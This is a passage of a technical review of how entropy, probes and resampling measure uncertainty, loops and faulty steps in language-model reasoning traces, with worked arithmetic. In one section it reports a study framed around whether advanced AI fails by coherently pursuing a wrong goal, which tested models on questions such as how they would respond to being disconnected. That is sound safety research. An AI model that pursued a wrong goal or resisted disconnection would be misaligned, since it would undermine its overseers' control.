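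On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 across seven reasoning models, and SINdex alone had 0.74 to 0.78. Removing the contradiction score from RACE lowered its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03, more than removing any other part did. The contradiction score alone did nearly as well as all four parts together. RACE took 49% longer than generating a single response, and SINdex took 41% longer.

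RACE compares traces one step at a time, so it could in principle identify a step that other traces contradict. Wang and colleagues tested only whether RACE detects a false final answer. A contradiction also doesn't show which trace is wrong.

### Finding faulty steps from hidden states

To test whether a method finds faulty steps, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Claude 4.5 label more than 200,000 one-sentence steps from over 10,000 traces. Human experts checked a sample. Each step got one label for whether it introduces something false or unsupported, and another for whether the reasoning up to that point rests on a false premise. A trace can recover from a false premise if a later step corrects it.

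They trained one probe on the model's hidden states for each label. The probe for single steps gives more weight to the later tokens of a sentence, and its output feeds into the probe for the reasoning so far. Both run while the model is still writing. These are their AUROCs:

| Model | Faulty step | False final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.81 |
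| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For Llama and Qwen, the probes identified faulty steps better than they predicted the final result, whereas entropy curves are more useful for predicting the result. This does not show that probes find faulty steps better than entropy does, because Lu and colleagues compared the probes only with other methods that use the model's internal representations.

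The probes missed the largest share of errors early in a trace, when a warning would help most. For Llama, the step probe caught only about a third of the faulty steps in the first third of a trace, but over 80% in the last third. About three-quarters of its warnings were correct throughout the trace. Yet it was better at ranking faulty steps above sound ones early on (AUROC 0.89) than near the end (0.82). Errors are rarer at the start, so the probe gives early errors lower scores, and a fixed threshold misses many of them. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

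The labels may also make the probes look better at finding individual faults than they are. Lu and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer to guide the labelling, so steps in failed traces may have been more likely to be labelled bad. A probe could then score well partly by recognising traces that will fail.

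## Is incoherent reasoning the same as high-entropy reasoning?

Incoherent and high-entropy reasoning overlap, but neither implies the other. A model stuck repeating one sentence has almost no token entropy. A model that nearly always answers correctly has low answer entropy, but its few errors can count as highly incoherent under the measure researchers now use for variation between attempts.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

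Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes follow no pattern. They give a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

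With squared error, we write each answer as a row of numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose the right option is A, and a model picks A half the time and B half the time. The right answer is (1, 0) and the average answer is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance between them is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is the bias². Each single answer is also 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5. The total error is 1 and the error-incoherence is 0.5. Here are some other cases:

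| Answers over many attempts | Answer entropy | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50%, one wrong option 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two wrong options, 50% each | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| One wrong option every time | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Four options, one of them right, 25% each | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Right 90%, one wrong option 10% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

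Variance behaves much like entropy in that it depends only on how the answers are spread and can be calculated without an answer key. Error-incoherence divides variance by error, which does require an answer key, and the result no longer tracks entropy. If a model only ever gives the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has higher error-incoherence than one that is right half the time, although its entropy is less than half as large.

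For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on log-probabilities, in which the central answer is a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a problem with this version when each attempt names a single option. If a model picks the right option in six attempts out of ten and the same wrong option in the other four, the ordinary average gives the right option 0.6. A geometric mean multiplies the probabilities, which shrinks the less frequent option to almost nothing and gives the right option about 0.996. Hardly any bias remains, so the error-incoherence is about 1, just as it would be if the model picked the wrong option once in a thousand attempts.

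This matters less for the overall results, because Hägele and colleagues add up variance and error over all questions before dividing, so a question that a model rarely gets wrong has little weight. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option instead of a single choice, and report similar trends with squared error.

### What the experiments found

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all with reasoning. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the software bugs, they recorded which of the project's automatic tests each attempt passed. They collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled each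 prompt three times, so the variance comes from differences between prompts as well as random sampling.

When they sorted questions by how long the models reasoned on average, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and type of task. For the software bugs, it rose with the number of actions. But harder questions also produce longer traces, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

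To control for difficulty, they split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while average accuracy was similar in both. But error-incoherence can be higher without the wrong answers being more scattered. Suppose the short attempts are always right on one question and always give the same wrong answer on another. Accuracy is 50% and error-incoherence is 0. If the long attempts are right half the time on each question and otherwise give a single wrong answer, accuracy is still 50%, but error-incoherence is 0.5.

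Users can set a reasoning budget for the commercial models. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all models except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between long and short attempts at the same question. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself, but the providers don't publish how the budgets work.

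Averaging several attempts had a larger effect. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.5, averaging eight attempts reduces variance to about 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.11, but leaves the consistent mistakes in place.

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. Accuracy improved with size in every group. On hard questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

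The fall on easy questions may partly reflect mistakes in the answer keys, which the method assumes are correct. If a strong model gives the true answer every time to a question with a wrong key, the method counts this as pure bias. Such questions make up more of the total error as the model makes fewer real mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias again fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The networks always chose the most probable token, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

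### Two objections

Critics of the study object that error-incoherence is not what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent. A model that almost never fails can score close to 1 if its failures are random. Such a model could work steadily towards a goal for days, which most people would call coherent.

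Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and revised their public summary. They now write about incoherence in errors, separate the type of error from how often errors happen, and call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". They still argue that the measure is relevant to safety, because a model that competently pursued a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. That is a reasonable use for the measure, but it describes the pattern of a model's failures rather than the quality of its reasoning.

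Another objection is that long attempts may vary more because of the questions, whichever model is answering. For many questions, only one or two answers may have a short argument that sounds plausible, while a long argument could be made for almost any option. The experiment can't exclude this explanation because the models determined the length of each attempt. The correlation holds either way, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate its cause.

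### How errors can agree more while incoherence rises

Althoubi's finding that wrong answers agree with each other more often when reasoning is switched on need not contradict the Hot Mess results. He compared answers with and without long reasoning on the same problems, while Hägele and colleagues kept reasoning on and compared long attempts with short ones. He also looked only at agreement among wrong answers, while error-incoherence includes variation between right and wrong answers.

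Both measures can even rise in the same comparison. Suppose that with reasoning off, a model splits its attempts evenly among the right answer and four wrong ones. With reasoning on, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Chance that two wrong answers agree | 0.25 | 1.00 |
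| Error-incoherence (squared error) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Answer entropy falls by more than half. The wrong answers now always agree, yet error-incoherence rises because the model is right more often.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

An experiment that sets the length of the reasoning gives better evidence of cause and effect. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning, the software blocked it, added the word "Wait" and made it continue. After each "Wait", they sampled several answers and measured their entropy. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the MATH-500 problems:

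| Average length of reasoning | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,657 tokens (natural stopping point) | 0.02 | 83.2% |
| 4,983 tokens | 0.12 | about 1.5 points higher |
| 16,109 tokens | 3.0 | 78.3% |

On grade-school maths, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% with a little extra reasoning, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Using the same number of tokens for self-consistency instead raised accuracy by about 10 points over a single normal attempt.

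Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the answers. If a model's answers cluster around the wrong place, spreading them out a little puts more of them near the right answer, but spreading them further puts too many far away. They conclude that the early gains are an illusion caused by randomness. This explanation assumes that extra thinking spreads the answers without moving their centre. They did not test that assumption, and the first "Wait" may have led the model to correct some mistakes.

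The entropy of 3.0 is also too high to be the entropy of the final answers alone. If the right answer has an average probability of 78%, an average entropy of 3.0 would require around 90,000 different wrong answers per question. The formula in the paper averages the surprisal of the sampled answer text, so the figure probably includes variation in wording. Entropy rose when the model had to continue, but we can't tell how much of the rise came from disagreement about the answer.

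Althoubi notes that these models had very low entropy when they stopped reasoning on their own, which fits his finding that reasoning concentrates answers. Hägele and colleagues caution that adding "Wait" may not have the same effect as a model reasoning longer on its own. This caution and the small benefit of larger budgets suggest that what makes a model reason longer matters more than how many tokens it uses.

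### Repetition loops

The clearest example of incoherence with low entropy is a trace that stops making progress. Each sentence may still follow from the one before it, so no step is incoherent in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied this in GPT-2, an early language model. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several sampling methods and counted how many ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. The surprisal column is the logarithm of the perplexity they report:

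| Text | Average surprisal per token | Ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 0.41 | 73.7% |
| Sampled at temperature 1 | 3.12 | 0.2% |
| Written by people | 2.52 | 0.3% |

The model's most predictable text was repetitive, and its least predictable text was often nonsense. Human writing fell between the two in predictability. When the model continued a news story about stranded whales, one version repeated a sentence about a 50 per cent increase, while a sampled version mentioned a bird called an "umidauda".

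Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated, and that this holds even for most phrases chosen at random. Token entropy therefore falls towards zero inside a repetitive loop.

Looping became less common as models improved, but it returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine of them on problems from AIME, sampling 20 responses per problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature 0, these were some of the rates:

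| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the model that taught OpenThinker3 | 4% |

If OpenThinker3 had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more than its teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore think that errors in learning are a main cause of loops. Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

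To study how such errors lead to loops, they trained a small network to navigate a maze-like graph where five paths leave a junction. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct path 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. The network easily learns when to go back but can't learn which path is correct, so we would expect it to divide the 0.7 among the five paths, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, would then be the most probable move, and at temperature 0 the network would choose it every time. The actual network reached the goal only 5% of the time, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

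The entropy of this choice, with one option at 0.3 and five at 0.14, is 1.74 nats, which is high. So a loop can begin where the model is very uncertain about how to make progress, and repetition then makes it confident. Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in real traces, where the probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of a loop and became increasingly concentrated as it continued. Averaging token entropy over the whole trace would hide the uncertain beginning, because thousands of confident repetitions would dominate the average.

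Loops can also come from repeating the same mistake. In one problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3 made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph with a network that had learned to choose almost evenly among the five paths. Its small preferences persisted, and its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature 0 it reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at a higher temperature.

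### What temperature can and cannot fix

A higher temperature helps a model leave a loop by making it more likely to draw a less probable token. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), models given very long documents reached the output length limit most often at temperature 0 and least often at 1.0. The study counts every response that reached the limit as a loop, though some may just have been long.

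Sampling doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Pipis and colleagues took a trace from the smaller OpenThinker3, the student model, up to the point where its final loop began. They had the student and its teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's. In the first graph task, a network trained on examples that included some exploration of other paths needed 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would need 25.

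Raising the temperature does little to reduce looping in a badly damaged model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compressed two Qwen3 models to two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced looping from 28.8% to 18.0% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but only from 94.6% to 90.2% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Breakdown at high temperature

Raising the temperature too far produces incoherence with high entropy. A language model gives tiny probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, and Holtzman and colleagues blame this "unreliable tail" for the nonsense in sampled text. Even if the tail has only 2% of the probability at each position, a 200-token passage has a 98% chance of including at least one token from it. After sampling such a token, the model continues from text unlike anything it was trained on. To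 cut off the tail, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, which many systems now use.

A small increase in temperature can greatly increase the total probability of unlikely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1, one sensible token has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally. Raising the temperature to 1.3 increases the combined probability of those 10,000 tokens from 1% to about 20%, and token entropy from 0.15 to 2.3 nats.

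*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that six collapsed between temperatures 1.0 and 1.3, giving responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. The other models kept their accuracy, and excluding low-probability tokens did not improve them at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. A different post-training of the same base model halved the collapse.

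At high temperature, a solution can collapse into gibberish or into endless repetition. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to find the first sentence where a solution breaks down, and it counts both as breakdowns. A response that runs to the length limit at temperature 1.3 could therefore have very high token entropy if it is gibberish, or almost none if it is repetition.

### Which failures entropy can reveal

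A single threshold on token entropy can't catch both loops and gibberish, because entropy is low in loops and high in gibberish. A detector could flag both extremes, but low entropy is also normal when a model copies a formula or finishes a word. Searching the text for repeated passages is an easier way to find loops and doesn't require probabilities. A loop does not always mean the reasoning failed. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models often found an answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it.

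Answer entropy can miss a breakdown that happens in every attempt, as with the "null" answers in Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' experiment, unless the software counts unfinished attempts separately. When the attempts finish with different answers, answer entropy detects the variation well. Error-incoherence requires an answer key, so it can be used to describe a model's failures on a test but not to warn a user about a new question.

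A fluent step with a missing premise is harder to detect. Suppose a trace contains the step "Next, we add 42 to 16", but nothing earlier establishes the 42. If the model gave several numbers similar probabilities, token entropy is high at "42". If it gave 42 nearly all the probability, entropy is low, and every attempt may make the same leap and reach the same answer. Entropy at that token only reflects how many other numbers the model might have written, so someone has to check whether the earlier steps support the 42.

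## Do high-entropy tokens mark real choices between lines of reasoning?

Some do, but many mark only a choice of wording. Few tokens in a reasoning trace have high entropy, and they include words like "suppose" and "however", where the argument could turn. Training a model on only the high-entropy tokens has worked well. But entropy does not show whether the alternative tokens would lead to different reasoning. Testing that requires putting each alternative into the trace and letting the model continue from there.

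### Which tokens have high entropy

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy in more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the model was almost certain of them. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is close to the 0.69 nats of an even choice between two tokens. The researchers call this top 20% "forking tokens" because they believe these tokens steer the reasoning down one path or another.

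They also averaged entropy for each token that appeared more than 100 times. The averages were highest for words that connect steps ("wait", "however", "thus", "because") and words that introduce assumptions ("suppose", "given", "define"), and lowest for word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

A high average entropy for "thus" means that the model could often have written something else instead. The alternative might be "however", which could send the argument in another direction, or "so", which means much the same as "thus".

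### Changing the temperature at forking tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues then sampled forking tokens at one temperature and all other tokens at another. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at other tokens could produce nonsense.

We would expect much of this pattern even if forking tokens affected only the wording. Where one token has a probability of 0.999, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, while raising it can cause the breakdown described in the previous section. The loss of accuracy at low temperature is better evidence because it shows that variety at forking tokens helps, but it might help by preventing loops, which Pipis and colleagues found to be common at temperature 0.

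### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The best-known evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

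Wang, Yu and colleagues used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. These are the averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens per response, all → top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
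| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model went from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. The team concludes that forking tokens account for nearly all the improvement from RLVR. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Training on the top 20% worked better there too, but they find this less convincing because both versions scored poorly.

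A simpler explanation is that training hardly changes the probabilities of near-certain tokens anyway. Training adjusts a model's logits, and raising a token's logit by a small amount d raises its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises by 0.025 and one of 0.999 by 0.0001. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, compares a model's probabilities before and after training at 2,048 positions in maths solutions. The higher-entropy half of those positions accounted for 99.8% of the change. The same arithmetic applies wherever a model is uncertain, even if the choice is only between "thus" and "so".

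A fair test also needs a comparison with a random fifth of the tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, made one with the base version of Qwen3-8B:

| Tokens used in training | AIME | MATH | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 71.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 33.7% |
| High entropy only | 1.8% | 74.4% | 34.4% |

Training on the random tokens worked nearly as well as training on all of them, probably because they are a representative sample. So good results from training on a fifth of the tokens don't show that those tokens are special. High-entropy tokens gave the best result on MATH but the worst on AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks. This comparison covers only the 8-billion-parameter model, for which Wang, Yu and colleagues had also found little benefit. The gains in their larger models may have a different cause.

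### Connectors, self-checks and rare steps

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, looked for signs of exploration in maths solutions by the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Three kinds of text had higher average entropy than the rest:

- **Connectors and reasoning verbs**, such as "because", "however", "first" and "suggest", which they identified with word lists.
- **Self-checks**, which they identified by searching for sentences with words like "verify" or "check".
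- **Rare steps**, which they identified after reinforcement learning. They converted each sentence to a vector that represents its meaning and measured its distance from the five closest sentences by the base model. The most distant 10% counted as rare.

These labels pick out text that looks like exploration, but they don't show that another token would have led to a different line of reasoning. For example, the word lists count every "first", even where "to begin" would have introduced the same step.

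The team used this correlation to change the training signal. They add a bonus to the advantage A of each token, depending on its entropy H:

new advantage = A + min(αH, |A|/κ).

With GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. In a correct solution with an advantage of 1, a token with an entropy of 0.1 gets an adjusted advantage of 1.04, and one with an entropy of 1.5 gets 1.5, the maximum. In a wrong solution with an advantage of −1, tokens with the same entropies get −0.96 and −0.5. Training therefore reinforces high-entropy tokens more than low-entropy ones when the solution is correct, and penalizes them less when it is wrong.

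In correct solutions, the bonus reinforces the token drawn at an uncertain position. This makes that token more likely, so entropy falls there and the bonus shrinks. The bonus doesn't reward the model for becoming more uncertain, because the software treats H as a fixed number when it updates the model. The method improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. But it gives the bonus to every uncertain token, so we can't tell from these gains which of those tokens mark real choices.

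The same words can also appear when reasoning goes wrong. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three R1-distilled models, with entropy concentrated in transition words (*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*). They interpret a burst of these words as a sign that the model has left the correct reasoning path. In their example, a model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a mistake while checking the result, and then gets stuck writing "Wait" repeatedly. In cases like this, the token may mark a real choice about whether to abandon a correct answer. Their method stops the reasoning when average entropy over recent tokens rises too far above the average for the whole trace.

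### How many high-entropy tokens serve planning?

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates tokens that plan a solution from those that carry it out. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but planning tokens made up less than 10% of that high-entropy group. It concludes that high entropy is a poor way to identify planning tokens, because many high-entropy tokens only vary the phrasing or the calculation.

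How much this proves depends on how they identified planning tokens:

1. They collected every run of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
2. They grouped runs with similar meanings, so that "let's try another approach" and "let's try a different way" would count together.
3. They counted how many solutions contained each group and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

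Every token inside one of these phrases counts as planning, and all others count as "execution". The team says the list is not exhaustive, so some planning tokens must be counted as execution. The list may miss the most important ones. For example, "factor the quartic" names the method, but it appears in few solutions and would probably fail the frequency test, whereas "let's try a different approach" fits almost any problem. Common phrases that have nothing to do with planning can also pass the test. The team found that removing 30% of the phrases left the training curves looking much the same, but this does not test the 10% figure.

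Planning tokens are also sparse, which limits their share of the high-entropy tokens. Suppose 30% of all tokens have high entropy, 4% of all tokens are planning tokens, and 60% of those planning tokens have high entropy. Planning tokens then make up 0.04 × 0.6/0.3 = 8% of the high-entropy tokens, twice their share of all tokens. Even if every planning token had high entropy, they would make up only 13%.

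The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that most high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. But it does not show that over 90% of them affect only the wording, because nobody resampled the traces to see what the alternative tokens would have led to.

Giving planning tokens a larger advantage in training improved most results. The accuracy of the base version of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 rose from 24.9% with GRPO to 31.0%, though that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 8.9% to 8.3%. We can't tell from these results whether it is better to emphasize planning tokens or the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, because the method was compared only with ordinary GRPO.

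Teams that use entropy to decide where to branch have also found high entropy at irrelevant positions. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that branches solutions at high-entropy tokens, has to exclude positions such as white space, brackets and formatting symbols. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), the highest-entropy tokens often clustered in one part of the solution. Measuring entropy by sentence gave better branching points than measuring it by token, even when the chosen tokens were forced further apart.

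*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found high entropy just after paragraph breaks in wrong AIME solutions by four reasoning models. Of the 5% of positions with the highest entropy, 18–35% were within two tokens of a paragraph break, though breaks made up only 2–3% of all positions. The paper concludes that every paragraph break is a forking point, but a paragraph can open in many ways without changing the argument. Yeh and colleagues similarly found that uncertainty in biographies was highest at the start of a sentence.

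### Replacing entropy with another formula

In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) object that very different distributions can have the same entropy. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the distribution at each position deviates from the average over the response. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. On average, Qwen2.5 models trained on the 10% of tokens that deviated most had a pass@4 about 5% higher than those trained on the 20% with the highest entropy.

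A large deviation can occur where the model has no choice to make. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains one rare technical term, and the model is certain of the term's last token, which appears nowhere else in the response. The entropy there is zero, but the deviation is 0.69, almost the maximum. An even split between two equally rare tokens would score about the same. The measure therefore depends on how unusual a position is as well as how uncertain the model is there. It may still be useful for training, but the gain in pass@4 does not show that it finds choices between lines of reasoning.

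*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin, which is the difference between the two largest token probabilities. A long tail of unlikely tokens can make entropy high even when one token is the clear favourite. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is 1.25, nearly twice that of a coin toss between two tokens. The margin is 0.9 for that distribution and 0 for the coin toss, so it correctly ranks the coin toss as the closer decision.

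Their method shifts credit towards tokens with small margins without changing the average over a solution. If three tokens in a right solution have margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, they get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the solution's advantage. In a wrong solution the order is reversed, so the token with the smallest margin is penalised least. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.0% accuracy over six maths benchmarks, compared with 29.4% with GRPO. Its answers also became two to three times longer, and the experiments can't separate the gain in accuracy from the increase in length. The team compared the method only with GRPO and explicitly does not claim that the margin finds forks better than entropy does.

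*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) proposes another index, which combines entropy with the probability of the token drawn. Like entropy and the margin, it gives an even split between "Thus" and "So" the same score as an even split between "factor" and "substitute", so it doesn't distinguish a choice of wording from a choice of method.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead blanks out one token in a finished trace and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. But the rest of the trace stays in place, so if the word "factor" is followed by the factors themselves, blanking "factor" may change those probabilities very little, even though that word determined everything after it.

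### Branching and resampling

To see what a token determines, the model has to write the rest of the trace again. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a test that does this. They use "forking token" in a stricter sense than Wang, Yu and colleagues, for a token whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. The test has four steps:

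1. The model writes one response, and the software records the probabilities at each position.
2. At each position, the software keeps the text up to that point and puts in each alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
3. The model writes 30 continuations from each alternative.
4. A second model extracts the final answers, and the researchers compare their distributions.

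Bigelow and colleagues compared only the answers. Finding choices between lines of reasoning also requires comparing the methods, because two methods can lead to the same answer, as with the two ways of finding 15% of 80.

Here is an invented example. A model has to say how many real solutions x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0 has. There are four: −2, −1, 1 and 2. The trace reaches a point where the model gives "Thus" and "So" a probability of 0.5 each. It writes "Thus we can" and then gives "factor" and "substitute" a probability of 0.5 each. Token entropy is 0.69 in both places. Factoring into (x² − 1)(x² − 4) usually leads to all four solutions. Substituting u = x² gives u = 1 or u = 4, and some continuations stop there and answer "two". With 100 continuations from each token, the results might be:

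| Next token | Continuations that factor | Continuations that substitute | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thus | 52 | 48 | 81 |
| So | 49 | 51 | 79 |
| factor | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| substitute | 0 | 100 | 65 |

The small differences between "Thus" and "So" could easily be due to chance, so choosing between them affects only the wording. The choice between "factor" and "substitute" determines the method and changes the success rate by 30 percentage points.

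Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, looking for sudden changes in the distribution of answers as each response progressed. They found at least one such change in 63% of responses when the task was to join the last letters of four names, 43% on the academic questions of MMLU, 27% on grade-school maths and none on a simple coin-flip task.

Some of these forks were real turning points. In one response, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly every continuation ended in Mia Sara. A stranger fork appeared in a maths problem, where the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or "by". In a physics problem, the answers changed only when the model wrote down the result, with a probability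 of 54% for a first digit of 9 and 29% for 8. That digit changes the answer, but it comes after the reasoning and doesn't choose between methods.

The team also estimated how often sampling would draw an alternative that greatly changes the distribution of answers. Depending on the task, a response had on average only a 13% to 33% chance of finishing without one. These figures may overstate how often such changes occur, since 30 continuations give noisy estimates. The formula also weights each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already favours probable ones. If two continuations differ by 5 nats in total surprisal, the more probable one counts about 150 times as much, so a few samples can dominate the result. However, the threshold was strict. With two possible answers, it required a shift of about 42 percentage points, so "factor" and "substitute" in the example above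 would not have qualified.

The main obstacle is cost. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each response, or about $2 with GPT-3.5, so they tested only 30 questions per task. The number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more positions to test and longer continuations from each. A reasoning trace ten times as long would take about 100 million tokens.

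### Does entropy predict where the forks are?

Testing only a few positions makes resampling affordable. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, compared positions where entropy rises sharply from one token to the next with positions where it hardly rises or falls. They chose the rise over the level because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. For each MATH-500 problem, they took five positions from the top 10% of rises and five from the bottom 10%, and generated 16 continuations from each:

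| | Sharp rise | Little or no rise |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, as a share of continuations | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Difference in wording between continuations | 0.287 | 0.216 |

This is direct evidence that entropy helps to locate forks, but the effect is modest. The 16 continuations gave about ten different answers after a sharp rise in entropy and between seven and eight otherwise. Much of the variation therefore arises later in the text, regardless of where the cut falls. The position of the cut could also explain part of the difference, since an earlier cut leaves more of the solution to rewrite.

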